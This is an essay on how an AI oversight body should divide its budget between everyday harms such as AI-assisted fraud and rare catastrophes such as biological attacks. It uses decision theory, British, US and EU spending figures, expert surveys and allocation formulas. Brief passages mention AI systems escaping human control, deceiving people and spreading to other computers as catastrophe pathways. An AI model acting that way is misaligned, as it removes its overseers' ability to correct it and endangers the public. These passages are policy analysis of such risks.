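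Other versions ignore small chances of making a difference. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with only a tiny chance of hitting it. If each operator ignores that chance and doesn't fire, to save the small cost, the asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth, although together they could probably have stopped it. Kokotajlo (2018) argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that the same reasoning would undermine the case for wearing a seatbelt, voting, and building safer nuclear reactors.

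A better reason to ignore some tiny probabilities is that nobody can estimate them. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, so it can be reasonable to round them to zero. An official who says a disaster has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance isn't reporting a measurement. This version of the rule has no fixed cut-off, because better evidence can make a smaller probability meaningful.

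Philosophers still disagree about the general problem. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* holds that people can reject fanaticism without much worry, since some of the difficulties with rejecting it affect fanatics too. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that a rational person may take a range of attitudes between the extremes.

An oversight body doesn't need to wait for agreement on a cut-off, because a 1% chance is 100 times Buffon's, the highest of the three. A rule that excluded 1% risks would also exclude most house fires.

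The worry about tiny probabilities can still apply to a single grant when it doesn't apply to the danger, because a programme's effect is smaller than the risk. Laboratory work that cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 0.9% has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing one, which is well above every cut-off. If it cuts the chance only to 0.99%, the figure is 1 in 10,000, which is Buffon's limit. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a digest of Kosonen's research, uses an estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. That is below Buffon's limit and slightly above Condorcet's.

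The mugging also depends on stakes that can grow without limit. If a government counts only the 8 billion people alive today and values each life at $10 million, the largest possible loss of life is $80 quadrillion. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of losing everyone is then an expected loss of $8. A 1 in a billion chance is an expected loss of $80 million, which is enough to distort a budget, and nobody can tell 1 in a billion from 1 in a trillion. An oversight body should therefore want a physical model or a long record to support a probability below roughly 1 in 10,000 before it spends much money on the risk. At 1%, the problem is just ordinary uncertainty in the estimate.

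### Learning from results

Work on common harms usually produces results within months, so an oversight body can drop what fails and try something else. The FBI received 22,000 complaints of AI-assisted fraud in 2025, or about 1,800 a month. If complaints arrived independently of one another, the monthly total would typically vary by about 43 from chance alone. A measure that cut fraud by 10% would remove about 180 complaints a month, which should be visible in the first month. Real complaints come in waves, so it might take a year to detect the drop.

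If a programme halved the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.5% a year, the expected number of attacks over 1,600 years would fall from 16 to 8. The gap would take about that long to reach twice the typical chance variation, the usual minimum for noticing an effect.

Suppose an oversight body spends £10 million a year on one measure at a time. Half of the available measures prevent £30 million of losses a year, and the other half do nothing. If the body can see the result after a year, it keeps a measure that works and replaces one that doesn't.

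| Year | Average loss prevented with feedback | Average loss prevented without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £15m | £15m |
| 2 | £22.5m | £15m |
| 3 | £26.3m | £15m |
| 4 | £28.1m | £15m |
| 5 | £29.1m | £15m |
| Total | £121m | £75m |

Over five years, the same money prevents about 60% more harm where the oversight body can learn than where it can't. Catastrophe measures would have to start out about 60% more effective per dollar to prevent as much harm.

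Some evidence suggests that agencies analyse frequent harms better. Mueller and Stewart report that a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's methods in 2010. The committee called the methods for natural hazards "near state of the art" and noted that the department had checked them against extensive data. It found no methods for terrorism that were good enough to support decisions. But the department had also made little effort. According to an earlier paper by Mueller and Stewart, when Congress's auditors asked the department to compare the costs and benefits of scanning every US-bound shipping container, it replied that the study would be too burdensome. Mueller and Stewart think a few skilled analysts could have done it within a year.

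Oversight bodies can therefore close part of the feedback gap by running tests. They can time how quickly a laboratory identifies a pathogen, and they can hire a team to order dangerous DNA and see which suppliers notice. If such tests had correctly distinguished the useful measures from the useless ones, the two columns in the table would be identical. In practice the tests will be less accurate, because a laboratory can pass every drill and still fail in a real emergency.

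Feedback from common harms can mislead as well. Fraud complaints may fall because victims have given up reporting, or because criminals have switched to a kind of fraud that nobody counts yet. The advantage also stops growing once the body has found measures that work. In the example, almost all of the improvement comes in the first three years. After that, the next pound may do more good if it goes to work on attacks.

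### Identified and statistical victims

Suppose £1 million can either rescue a miner trapped underground or pay for ventilation that will save three miners over the next ten years. Many people would rescue the trapped miner, although the ventilation would save more lives. The trapped miner is an identified victim, while the other three are statistical victims because nobody can say who they will be.

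Contractualism may justify giving common present harms the larger share. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's complaint counts separately, so a million people with headaches can't outweigh one person who will die. This rules out the usual method of adding up expected losses.

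Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Some take the *ex ante* view, which judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. Frick (2015) defends a version of it in *Contractualism and social risk*. Suppose the government can spend £10 million either to save one patient who will certainly die without it, or to cut the risk of dying in a pandemic by 1 in 10 million for each of 60 million people. The pandemic work saves six lives on average. But on the *ex ante* view, the patient has the stronger claim, because the patient will die without the money, while each of the 60 million would lose only a tiny chance of survival.

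This makes the answer depend heavily on what people know about who will be harmed. If a doctor could name the six people the pandemic would kill, each of them would have as strong a claim as the patient, and the government might have to change its decision. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen lists this sensitivity to people's identities as one of the main problems with the view. The alternative, known as the *ex post* view, is to judge a policy by the harm people actually suffer. That gives the six strong claims even if nobody can name them in advance, but it also makes it hard to justify everyday activities such as driving, which will certainly kill somebody. Suikkanen suggests counting both the final harm and the risk each person faced.

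Zameska argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that even the *ex post* view should favour identified people, because contractualism is about justifying decisions to actual individuals. The trapped miner certainly exists and will certainly suffer, but next year's attack may never have a victim to whom anyone owes an explanation. Zameska therefore rejects the principle that equal expected deaths always deserve equal treatment.

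Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualist principles can guide ordinary policy. She finds that many of them add up harms under another name. She finds that the rest work only in a few unusual cases and would forbid almost all normal activities, because nearly every activity puts somebody at risk.

Even if contractualists are right, most victims of common harms are statistical too. When a government sets next year's budget, it knows that flu will kill thousands of people but not which ones. The 45,000 Americans who died of flu in 2024–25 were no easier to name in advance than the victims of a pandemic. The contractualist argument is therefore a good reason to treat patients and compensate fraud victims, but a much weaker reason to prevent common harms rather than catastrophes.

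The argument does have some force where a common harm falls on a particular group. The chance of dying of flu that winter was about 1 in 7,500 across the whole population, but about 1 in 1,900 for people aged 65 and over. On the *ex ante* view, older people have a stronger complaint than the average suggests, and a government should give their deaths more weight than the same number spread evenly.

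### One accident that kills 100 people

Studies have mostly failed to find that the public thinks deaths are worse when many people die in one accident. Some safety rules give such accidents extra weight on that theory, which would be a reason to move money towards catastrophes if it were true.

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, asked people in London about deaths on the Underground and on the roads. Respondents valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50% more highly, but they cared more about features of the setting, such as how little control passengers have, than about the chance that many people might die together. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, asked members of the public and experts on natural hazards to choose between accidents that would kill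 up to 100 people. Neither group was especially keen to avoid the large ones.

The wording of a question can change the answer. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes an experiment in which people chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78% chose the gamble. A government could therefore get public support for either the certain option or the gamble by choosing its words.

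People may still care about what a large accident reveals. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that the number of deaths is a poor guide to an accident's wider effects. An accident that kills few people can do great damage if it suggests that a technology is out of control. Mueller and Stewart find a similar pattern in terrorism. The Fort Hood shooting of 2009 killed 13 people and caused little wider economic loss, while the Boston bombing killed three and shut down much of the city. Mueller and Stewart prefer to value each death at the ordinary rate and add any wider losses separately, although a study for the Department of Homeland Security recommended counting deaths from terrorism double.

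It is sensible for an oversight body to count 100 separate deaths as much as 100 at once, because surveys of how people weigh deaths in accidents don't support giving general extra weight to deaths that happen together. But the surveys covered accidents that a country could easily absorb, so they can't show how people would weigh a disaster that killed a million people and overwhelmed the hospitals.

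### Keeping public support

People who have already lost money or relatives can complain, vote and demand an explanation. Campaigners on present harms argue that a public body owes these people an answer. If it keeps talking about hypothetical disasters instead, they say, it may lose its budget or its powers, and could not then prevent either kind of harm.

This prediction is only partly convincing. After 9/11, public pressure pushed money towards preventing rare attacks. By 2008 the United States was spending $15 billion more on homeland security than on fighting all crime, according to figures that Mueller and Stewart quote. An agency can also get into trouble for doing too much everyday work, as the CDC did in 2025. An AI oversight body that has seen plenty of fraud and no attacks may find more support for its work on fraud, but a single attack could quickly reverse that.

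Mueller and Stewart also think officials exaggerate how much public pressure limits their choices. They argue that voters have often accepted restrained responses to terrorism, and that officials have a duty to explain the real size of a risk. An oversight body under pressure to spend its whole budget on fraud has the same duty.

If the argument is about fairness, it has to include the people who would die in a catastrophe. Most of them are alive now and pay the same taxes as the fraud victims. They don't complain because they won't know who they are until it is too late, and nobody makes the claim for them. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening this year and would kill 100,000 people, leaving them out means ignoring 1,000 expected deaths this year.

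Moving a little more money to common harms to keep public support may cost very little. In the £100 million example, the best split was £56 million for fraud and £44 million for attacks. Moving another £10 million to fraud would raise the total expected loss by only about £4 million, which is probably worth it if the body would otherwise lose its powers. Moving £20 million would raise the loss by about £15 million, and moving all £44 million would raise it by £66 million, so giving way to every complaint soon becomes far more expensive.

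## How AI oversight money is divided now

A new AI oversight body can't simply copy another country's split, because governments publish budgets by department and programme rather than by kind of harm. Britain publishes enough for a rough estimate, but even there, spending on catastrophes is much easier to find than spending on common present harms.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, often before companies release them. Budget documents from DSIT (2026) list £69 million for its research in 2025–26. For 2026–27, DSIT planned £60 million, a cut of 13%. The department's annual report, DSIT (2026), includes £240 million for the institute in a four-year settlement to March 2030, also an average of £60 million a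 year.

These documents show the institute's budget as a single line, with no breakdown by harm, but not all of it is spent on catastrophic risks. Kyle (2025), the science secretary's letter to a parliamentary committee when the institute's name changed from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, says it would work on chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, but also on fraud and child sexual abuse. Common harms would get £6 million of the 2026–27 budget if a tenth went to fraud and abuse, or £20 million if a third did.

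The trend is also hard to follow. DSIT lists no separate research spending on the institute for 2024–25 because it treats the institute as having started in April 2025, although the institute had existed since November 2023. DSIT also says its research figures are not firm commitments.

AISI also depends on the goodwill of AI companies to test their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share them. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. For the 17 days before access returned, the institute had the same money and staff as before, but it could not count on seeing new models before their release.

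### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced about £600 million for AI. The amounts below come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

| Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| AI Security Institute | £120m |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65m |
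| A centre that uses AI to find cyber weaknesses | £70m |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m |
| Investment in British AI companies | £60m |
| AI research and procurement contracts | £60m |
| Local AI work, through regional mayors | £30m |
| Research on AI's economic effects | £23m |
| Chip design academy | £18m |
| Prize for AI solutions to policy problems | £15m |
| Total | £621m |

The first five lines, all for security, total £415 million, or two-thirds of the overall sum, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

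The Treasury's announcement gives no period for spending the institute's extra £120 million. Spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, the money would raise the budget from £60 million to £100 million a year, while spending it all in one year would triple the budget for that year only. Within five months, the government went from planning a 13% cut to promising extra money equal to two years of the institute's £60 million budget.

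It would be easy to describe the whole £415 million as spending on catastrophes, but every line could also reduce common harms. The biosecurity lab will start with earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Both would help in a natural outbreak. The cyber programmes will look for weaknesses that ordinary criminals can exploit as well as hostile states. The share for catastrophes therefore depends on who is counting:

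| Lines counted as catastrophe spending | Amount | Share of the £415m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity only | £165m | 40% |
| Biosecurity and the AI Security Institute | £285m | 69% |
| All the security lines | £415m | 100% |

Much of this money isn't for overseeing AI. The biosecurity lab will use AI to defend against disease and won't regulate the companies that make the models. Only the £120 million goes to a body whose main job is to test AI.

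The government is providing £100 million of the lab's headline budget of "up to £300 million". OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them, mostly as credits for using their own models. Credits can't pay a scientist's salary or equip a laboratory, and they are worth their full price only if the lab would otherwise have bought that much computing.

None of the budget lines mentions a regulator for data protection, online safety or consumer rights. The closest they come to funding to address a common harm is research on AI's economic effects, which the Treasury describes as £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs.

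### The regulators that handle everyday harms

Several British regulators deal with everyday AI harms as part of a much wider job. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, Ofcom regulates online platforms, and the Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law. Police forces and banks deal with most fraud.

One episode can involve several oversight bodies. In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that AISI's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. The minister replied that existing law already made some of those cases illegal. Ofcom and the ICO had opened investigations earlier that year, and their staff time counts as ordinary regulatory work. The episode is weak evidence that AISI needs more money for everyday harms, because AISI is a research institute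 with no legal powers and can't stop a company from releasing a product.

The published figures for these regulators can support opposite conclusions:

| Body, 2025–26 | Cost in DSIT's group accounts | Broader figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICO | £11m | £106.4m of spending |
| Ofcom | £34m | about £190m of income from fees and charges |
| AISI | no separate figure | £69m research budget |

The two regulators together have about £296 million (right-hand column), more than four times AISI's budget. Most of that money comes from the organisations they regulate, so the middle column shows only £45 million for them, much less than for AISI.

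The second comparison is better, but it overstates the money for AI harms. Ofcom also regulates broadcasting, telephone networks and the post. The ICO's *Financial Report* (2026) divides spending into categories such as staff, offices and computers, so it doesn't show how much went on AI. AI would have to account for about 23% of the two regulators' spending to match AISI's £69 million. Adding the consumer regulator, the police and the financial regulators would lower that percentage, possibly by a lot.

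Totals for AI oversight spending tend to overstate the share spent on preventing catastrophes. A few new bodies with "AI" in their names do this work, so their spending is easy to add up. Work on everyday harms is spread across dozens of older bodies that may not record whether a complaint involved AI.

General regulators also have many other demands on their time, so a large budget doesn't guarantee that anyone is working on a particular AI harm. Ofcom has to choose where to concentrate because the Online Safety Act covers 130 priority offences and more than 100,000 services, according to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* (2026).

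Some of the government's action on common harms barely appears in a budget. DSIT's annual report lists a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make people in photographs appear undressed, among the year's achievements. Passing a ban costs the department very little, but companies then have to pay to comply with it and police forces to enforce it.

### The United States

The closest American equivalent of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

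For fiscal 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up the institute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and enforces competition law, received about $426 million that year. If the FTC had spent 2.3% of that on AI, it would have matched the institute's funding. These figures are two years old, so they show the rough scale of the two bodies, not their current budgets.

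A total of AI oversight budgets would miss some spending, such as the FTC's work on AI. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children who use them. It opened further inquiries into AI companies in 2026. The FTC also pursues false advertising and telephone scams, and its lawyers could have spent the time they used for the chatbot inquiry on those cases.

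State governments combine oversight of the two kinds of harm even more. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general, who also prosecutes consumer fraud, enforces the law. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, provides for an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the largest developers. Spending under either law is hard to place in a national table of spending on catastrophes.

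### The European Union

The EU divides the work by type of AI system. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, while national authorities supervise most high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit.

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. That number is a poor measure of oversight, because some of the office's units promote AI research and innovation. It also leaves out the national authorities in 27 countries, which have most of the responsibility for everyday harms. As in Britain, oversight outside the central body is spread across many organisations and is harder to see.

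The timetable for the EU's AI Act is clearer evidence of priorities. Duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with extra requirements for models that pose "systemic" risks. The main duties on high-risk uses were due a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It proposed no similar delay for the core duties on the largest models. Companies that sell hiring software could therefore face their main duties more than two years after developers of the largest models.

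The Commission said companies needed more time because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The Act's bans on some everyday abuses, such as most uses of emotion recognition at work, took effect in February 2025, before the duties on models. The later deadline for high-risk systems therefore doesn't mean the Commission moved money from discrimination to catastrophes, but it does give national governments less reason to hire inspectors now.

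### Whether concern about catastrophe takes resources from present harms

Critics of the focus on catastrophe often argue that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

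Headlines about AI catastrophes made study participants more worried about catastrophes but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry, but a budget is fixed, at least within a year. A minister can become more worried about bioweapons without becoming less worried about fraud, and still move £10 million from fighting fraud to preventing bioweapons attacks. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while critics are usually concerned about years of news coverage and lobbying. A closer test would show people the same headlines and then ask them to divide a fixed sum, as Bechtel and Mannino did with $100 million for natural disasters.

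In *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Grunewald (2023) examined whether that year's sharp increase in talk of extinction had set back people working on present harms. He looked at new policies, internet searches, social media followings and fundraising by campaign groups, and found little sign that it had.

ChatGPT had made almost every AI topic more popular at the same time, which could hide a loss of funding. Suppose a group's income rose from £10 million to £15 million, but would have reached £20 million if nobody had been talking about extinction. Its accounts would show growth but not the £5 million it missed out on. Grunewald's evidence is stronger against a collapse in support for work on present harms than against a smaller loss of this kind. It also comes from before most of the government bodies described here had budgets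 worth comparing.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, argues that resources are skewed towards speculative future risks and away from people whom AI harms now. Britain's October package partly supports this claim, because it includes new money for AISI and biosecurity but none for the ICO or Ofcom. The regulators' full budgets are evidence against it. Even an uneven split isn't evidence that work on future risks has taken money from work on present harms, just as a large biodefence budget didn't prove that routine health work had lost money.

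Government funding for the ICO fell from £17.1 million to £7.9 million in 2025–26, the year AISI's separate research budget first appeared. This could reflect money moving from a present harm to a future one, but the ICO's income from data protection fees rose from £73.8 million to £98 million, and its total spending grew by 16%.

Fees make this kind of crowding out less likely in Britain. Since 2026–27, large online platforms have paid for Ofcom's online safety work, and the total can't exceed what that work costs, according to Ofcom's *Online safety fees*. If the Treasury closed AISI, those fees wouldn't increase. The two kinds of work compete for money mainly where both depend on taxes, as they do in police forces and government departments.

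They may compete more for people. AISI has over 100 technical staff and pays less than private companies, so it presumably attracts people who want to work in government, some of whom might otherwise have joined the ICO or Ofcom. A regulator could check this by recording where its AI specialists go when they leave and how long it takes to replace them, which would be more useful than another survey about headlines.

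Official attention is still partly on common present harms. DSIT places AISI's work under a goal called "technology you can trust". The annual report's one main indicator for that goal is the percentage of adults who say they have recently seen potentially harmful content or behaviour online. AISI could make a biological attack much less likely without changing that percentage.

### Objections to dividing harms in two

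Some philosophers think the argument over how to divide the money starts from a bad distinction between present harms and catastrophes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes two ways that AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. A "decisive" catastrophe happens suddenly, for example when a system far more capable than people escapes human control. An "accumulative" one builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and loss of trust, which gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse.

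If this is right, common harms cause part of the expected loss from catastrophes. In the invented country, a £40 billion biological attack has a 1% chance of happening each year. Years of AI-written scams could teach people there to ignore official messages. If that raised the cost of an attack to £60 billion, the expected loss would rise from £400 million to £600 million a year, and the extra £200 million would be due to the scams.

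A £10 million anti-fraud programme that prevents £20 million of fraud might also remove a tenth of that extra loss, which would bring its total benefit to £40 million a year. An oversight body that kept the two budgets entirely separate would overlook half of that benefit.

Kasirzadeh describes a plausible way for harms to build up, but nobody has measured how much a given amount of fraud weakens a country's response to an attack. Without such measurements, any agency could claim that its everyday work prevents the end of civilisation, and no record could disprove it. Many arguments for catastrophe spending have the same weakness. The claim is most believable when the agency can identify a specific link and test it, for instance by using a survey to find out whether scam victims are less likely to trust a genuine health warning.

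In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should mean any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Researchers often reserve the term for catastrophes from future systems, and treat bias, misinformation and privacy as side issues. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the two kinds of work have continuous methods and aims, and that people should judge each project on its merits.

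A lot of oversight capacity can be used against both common harms and catastrophes, which supports this view. The same weakness in a chatbot's safeguards may let one user write convincing scam messages and another ask for help with a pathogen. Several other national institutes already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and a regulator could use it to test for common harms too. Judging projects on their merits is also close to the marginal rule, which has no special category for catastrophes.

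The continuity has limits, though. A virologist can't easily investigate a biased hiring system, and an investigator who knows credit law can't judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Judging projects on their merits also requires looking beyond measured results, because relying on those alone would favour work on fraud.

It therefore makes sense to stop assuming that every project belongs to one side, but to keep recording where the money goes. A body could list its spending on common harms, catastrophes and shared capacity separately, and explain how it classified the difficult cases. AISI's single budget line avoids the arbitrary division that Harding and Kirk-Giannini dislike, but Parliament cannot see from it whether fraud gets a third of the money or almost nothing.

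## Working out a split for an AI oversight body

An AI oversight body can soon measure fraud well enough to apply the marginal rule, but for catastrophes it has to start with expert judgement.

### What the experts' estimates can tell a budget-holder

Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts from 37 countries is a good place to begin because it covers both everyday harms and catastrophes. It ran from September to November 2025. The experts rated only the kinds of risk they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk.

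These are the average chances of catastrophe for the five risks that the experts considered most severe:

| Risk | If nothing changes | With pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

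"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as designing weapons, deceiving people and spreading to other computers, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or the AI system itself. If nothing changes, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic efforts, only five stay above 10%, but all 24 remain at 5% or more.

A budget needs yearly figures. If the risk is the same every year, a 21.5% risk over five years is 1 − 0.785^(1/5), or about 4.7% a year, and the 12% figure is about 2.5% a year.

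Putting these numbers straight into a budget formula would be a mistake, mainly because "catastrophic" covers such different events. A million deaths counted, as did a $100 billion loss or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. At $10 million a life, the deaths are a hundred times as costly as the $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. One expert's 20% could therefore refer to a very expensive computer failure and another's to mass death.

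The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some AI risks may already cause more than $10 billion of damage each year, but they didn't adjust the level below. The £40 billion attack on the invented country, about $53 billion, falls into this gap.

Adding the percentages doesn't work either. An AI-assisted biological attack fits both of the top two categories, so adding them would count it twice. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because the risks probably overlap and rise together.

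The experts may also be too worried. They specialise in AI risk and some volunteered for the survey, and past research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but for a far worse event, with a threshold of 800 million deaths. The difference in definitions must explain part of the gap between these estimates and the survey's, but nobody knows how much. The survey's 95% range for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows only how much the average might move with a different group of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

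The fall from 21.5% to 12% comes with no estimate of cost, so it doesn't show what a given amount of spending would achieve. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of "pragmatic" efforts short to avoid steering the answers, so different experts may have imagined very different policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work. The survey is evidence that many specialists consider these risks far from negligible, but an oversight body still has to use other sources to estimate the marginal return on its spending.

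### Sorting harms by urgency and consequence

Qiao and colleagues, in their report for the World Internet Conference in November 2026, sort situations by urgency and potential severity, without using probabilities. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long there is to act. Severity depends on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

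| Urgency | Possible consequences | Main response | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Fairly limited | Act fast, warn people and help victims | Voice-cloning scams |
| Lower | Widespread and gradual | Monitor for years and adjust early | Effects on jobs and schooling |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before release and keep the ability to shut down | Help with biological weapons |
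| Lower | Limited and easy to correct | Routine checks and periodic review | Mistakes in office software |

The examples are only rough, because Qiao and colleagues classify particular situations and expect the same kind of risk to move around the grid.

The grid is useful for deciding what kind of work to fund. A fraud hotline can respond to a new scam within days, but a hotline for biological attacks would be too late. Testing a model before release may prevent such an attack, but it does little for someone who has already lost their savings to a scam.

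The grid is much less useful for deciding how much to buy. Scams and biological weapons are both urgent, and the grid gives no way to choose between them. It has no numerical thresholds, so an official who wants more money to address one harm can call it more urgent. It also leaves out cost. A body could use the grid to draw up a list of projects, then compare them by the harm each would prevent per pound.

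### How much the split depends on the probability

In the £100 million example, a 1% yearly chance of a £40 billion attack led to a split of £56 million for fraud and £44 million for attacks. Changing only the probability gives very different answers. If the chance is *P*% a year and the body spends £*y* million on attacks:

1. The expected loss from attacks, before any spending, is £400 million × *P*.
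2. The next £1 million spent on attacks prevents 4*P* exp(−0.01*y*), in millions of pounds.
3. The next £1 million spent on fraud prevents 8 exp(−0.02(100 − *y*)), which is 8 exp(0.02*y* − 2).
4. Setting the two equal gives *P*/2 = exp(0.03*y* − 2).
5. So *y* = (2 + ln(*P*/2)) ÷ 0.03.

For a 3% chance, *y* = (2 + 0.405) ÷ 0.03, or about 80. For a 0.2% chance, the formula gives −10. The body can't spend a negative amount, so it should spend everything on fraud.

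| Yearly chance of an attack | Spending on fraud | Spending on attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | £100m | nothing |
| 0.5% | £80m | £20m |
| 1% | £56m | £44m |
| 2% | £33m | £67m |
| 3% | £20m | £80m |
| 5% | £3m | £97m |
| 6% | nothing | £100m |

Attacks get none of the budget if the probability is below 0.27% and all of it above 5.4%. Between those values, each doubling of the probability moves about £23 million to attacks.

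Serious estimates can easily differ by more than that. The survey's figure is 4.7% a year, while the tournament's figures are all below 0.1%. Neither source describes a £40 billion attack on one country, so it would be wrong to set the budget from either. But if experts on that attack disagreed as widely, their estimates would support almost any split, since the survey's figure would give attacks £95 million and the tournament's would give them nothing.

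Suppose the body thinks 0.2%, 1% and 3% are equally likely to be the true chance of an attack. It should first average these probabilities, which gives 1.4%, and then use that figure to work out the split, which gives £55 million for attacks. Averaging the three splits instead would give only £41 million. That is too low because it doesn't account for the greater expected damage from attacks if the true chance is 3%.

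The next table compares four ways of planning. Each figure is the extra expected loss, compared with the best split for the true probability.

| Body plans for | True chance is 0.2% | True chance is 1% | True chance is 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | none | £66m | £447m |
| 1% | £47m | none | £98m |
| 3% | £171m | £60m | none |
| 1.4%, the average | £74m | £5m | £48m |

Planning for the average has the lowest extra loss across the three cases, at about £43 million, although it is never the best choice in hindsight. Spending nothing on attacks risks by far the largest mistake.

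Averaging gives a lot of power to whoever offers the highest estimate. Without the 3% estimate, the average falls to 0.6% and the attack budget to £27 million. Removing the 0.2% estimate has a smaller effect, raising the attack budget to £67 million. The body should therefore decide whose estimates to include, and how much weight to give each, before it sees the numbers.

### When shared work deserves the next pound

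So far, the body has chosen only between funding work on present harms and funding work on rare catastrophes. It could also fund capacity that serves both, such as incident reporting, model testing or technical staff. A simple rule determines when this is worthwhile.

Suppose £1 million of shared work reduces fraud by a fraction *f* of what £1 million of dedicated fraud work would, and reduces attack losses by a fraction *a* of what dedicated attack work would. If the body already funds both dedicated programmes and has divided the money well, the last £1 million in each prevents the same loss, *V*. The next £1 million of shared work then prevents:

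*fV* + *aV* = (*f* + *a*)*V*

Taking that £1 million from either dedicated programme gives up *V*, so shared work should get the money when *f* + *a* is more than 1. For example, a project that is 70% as good as dedicated work against fraud and 50% as good against attacks has a total of 1.2. At the £56 million and £44 million split, it would prevent about £3.1 million of losses for each £1 million, compared with £2.6 million for either kind of dedicated work.

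By this rule, a project that does some good against both harms can still be a worse use of money than dedicated work. If it is 40% as effective as dedicated work against each harm, its total is 0.8, which is less than 1, so the body should fund dedicated work instead.

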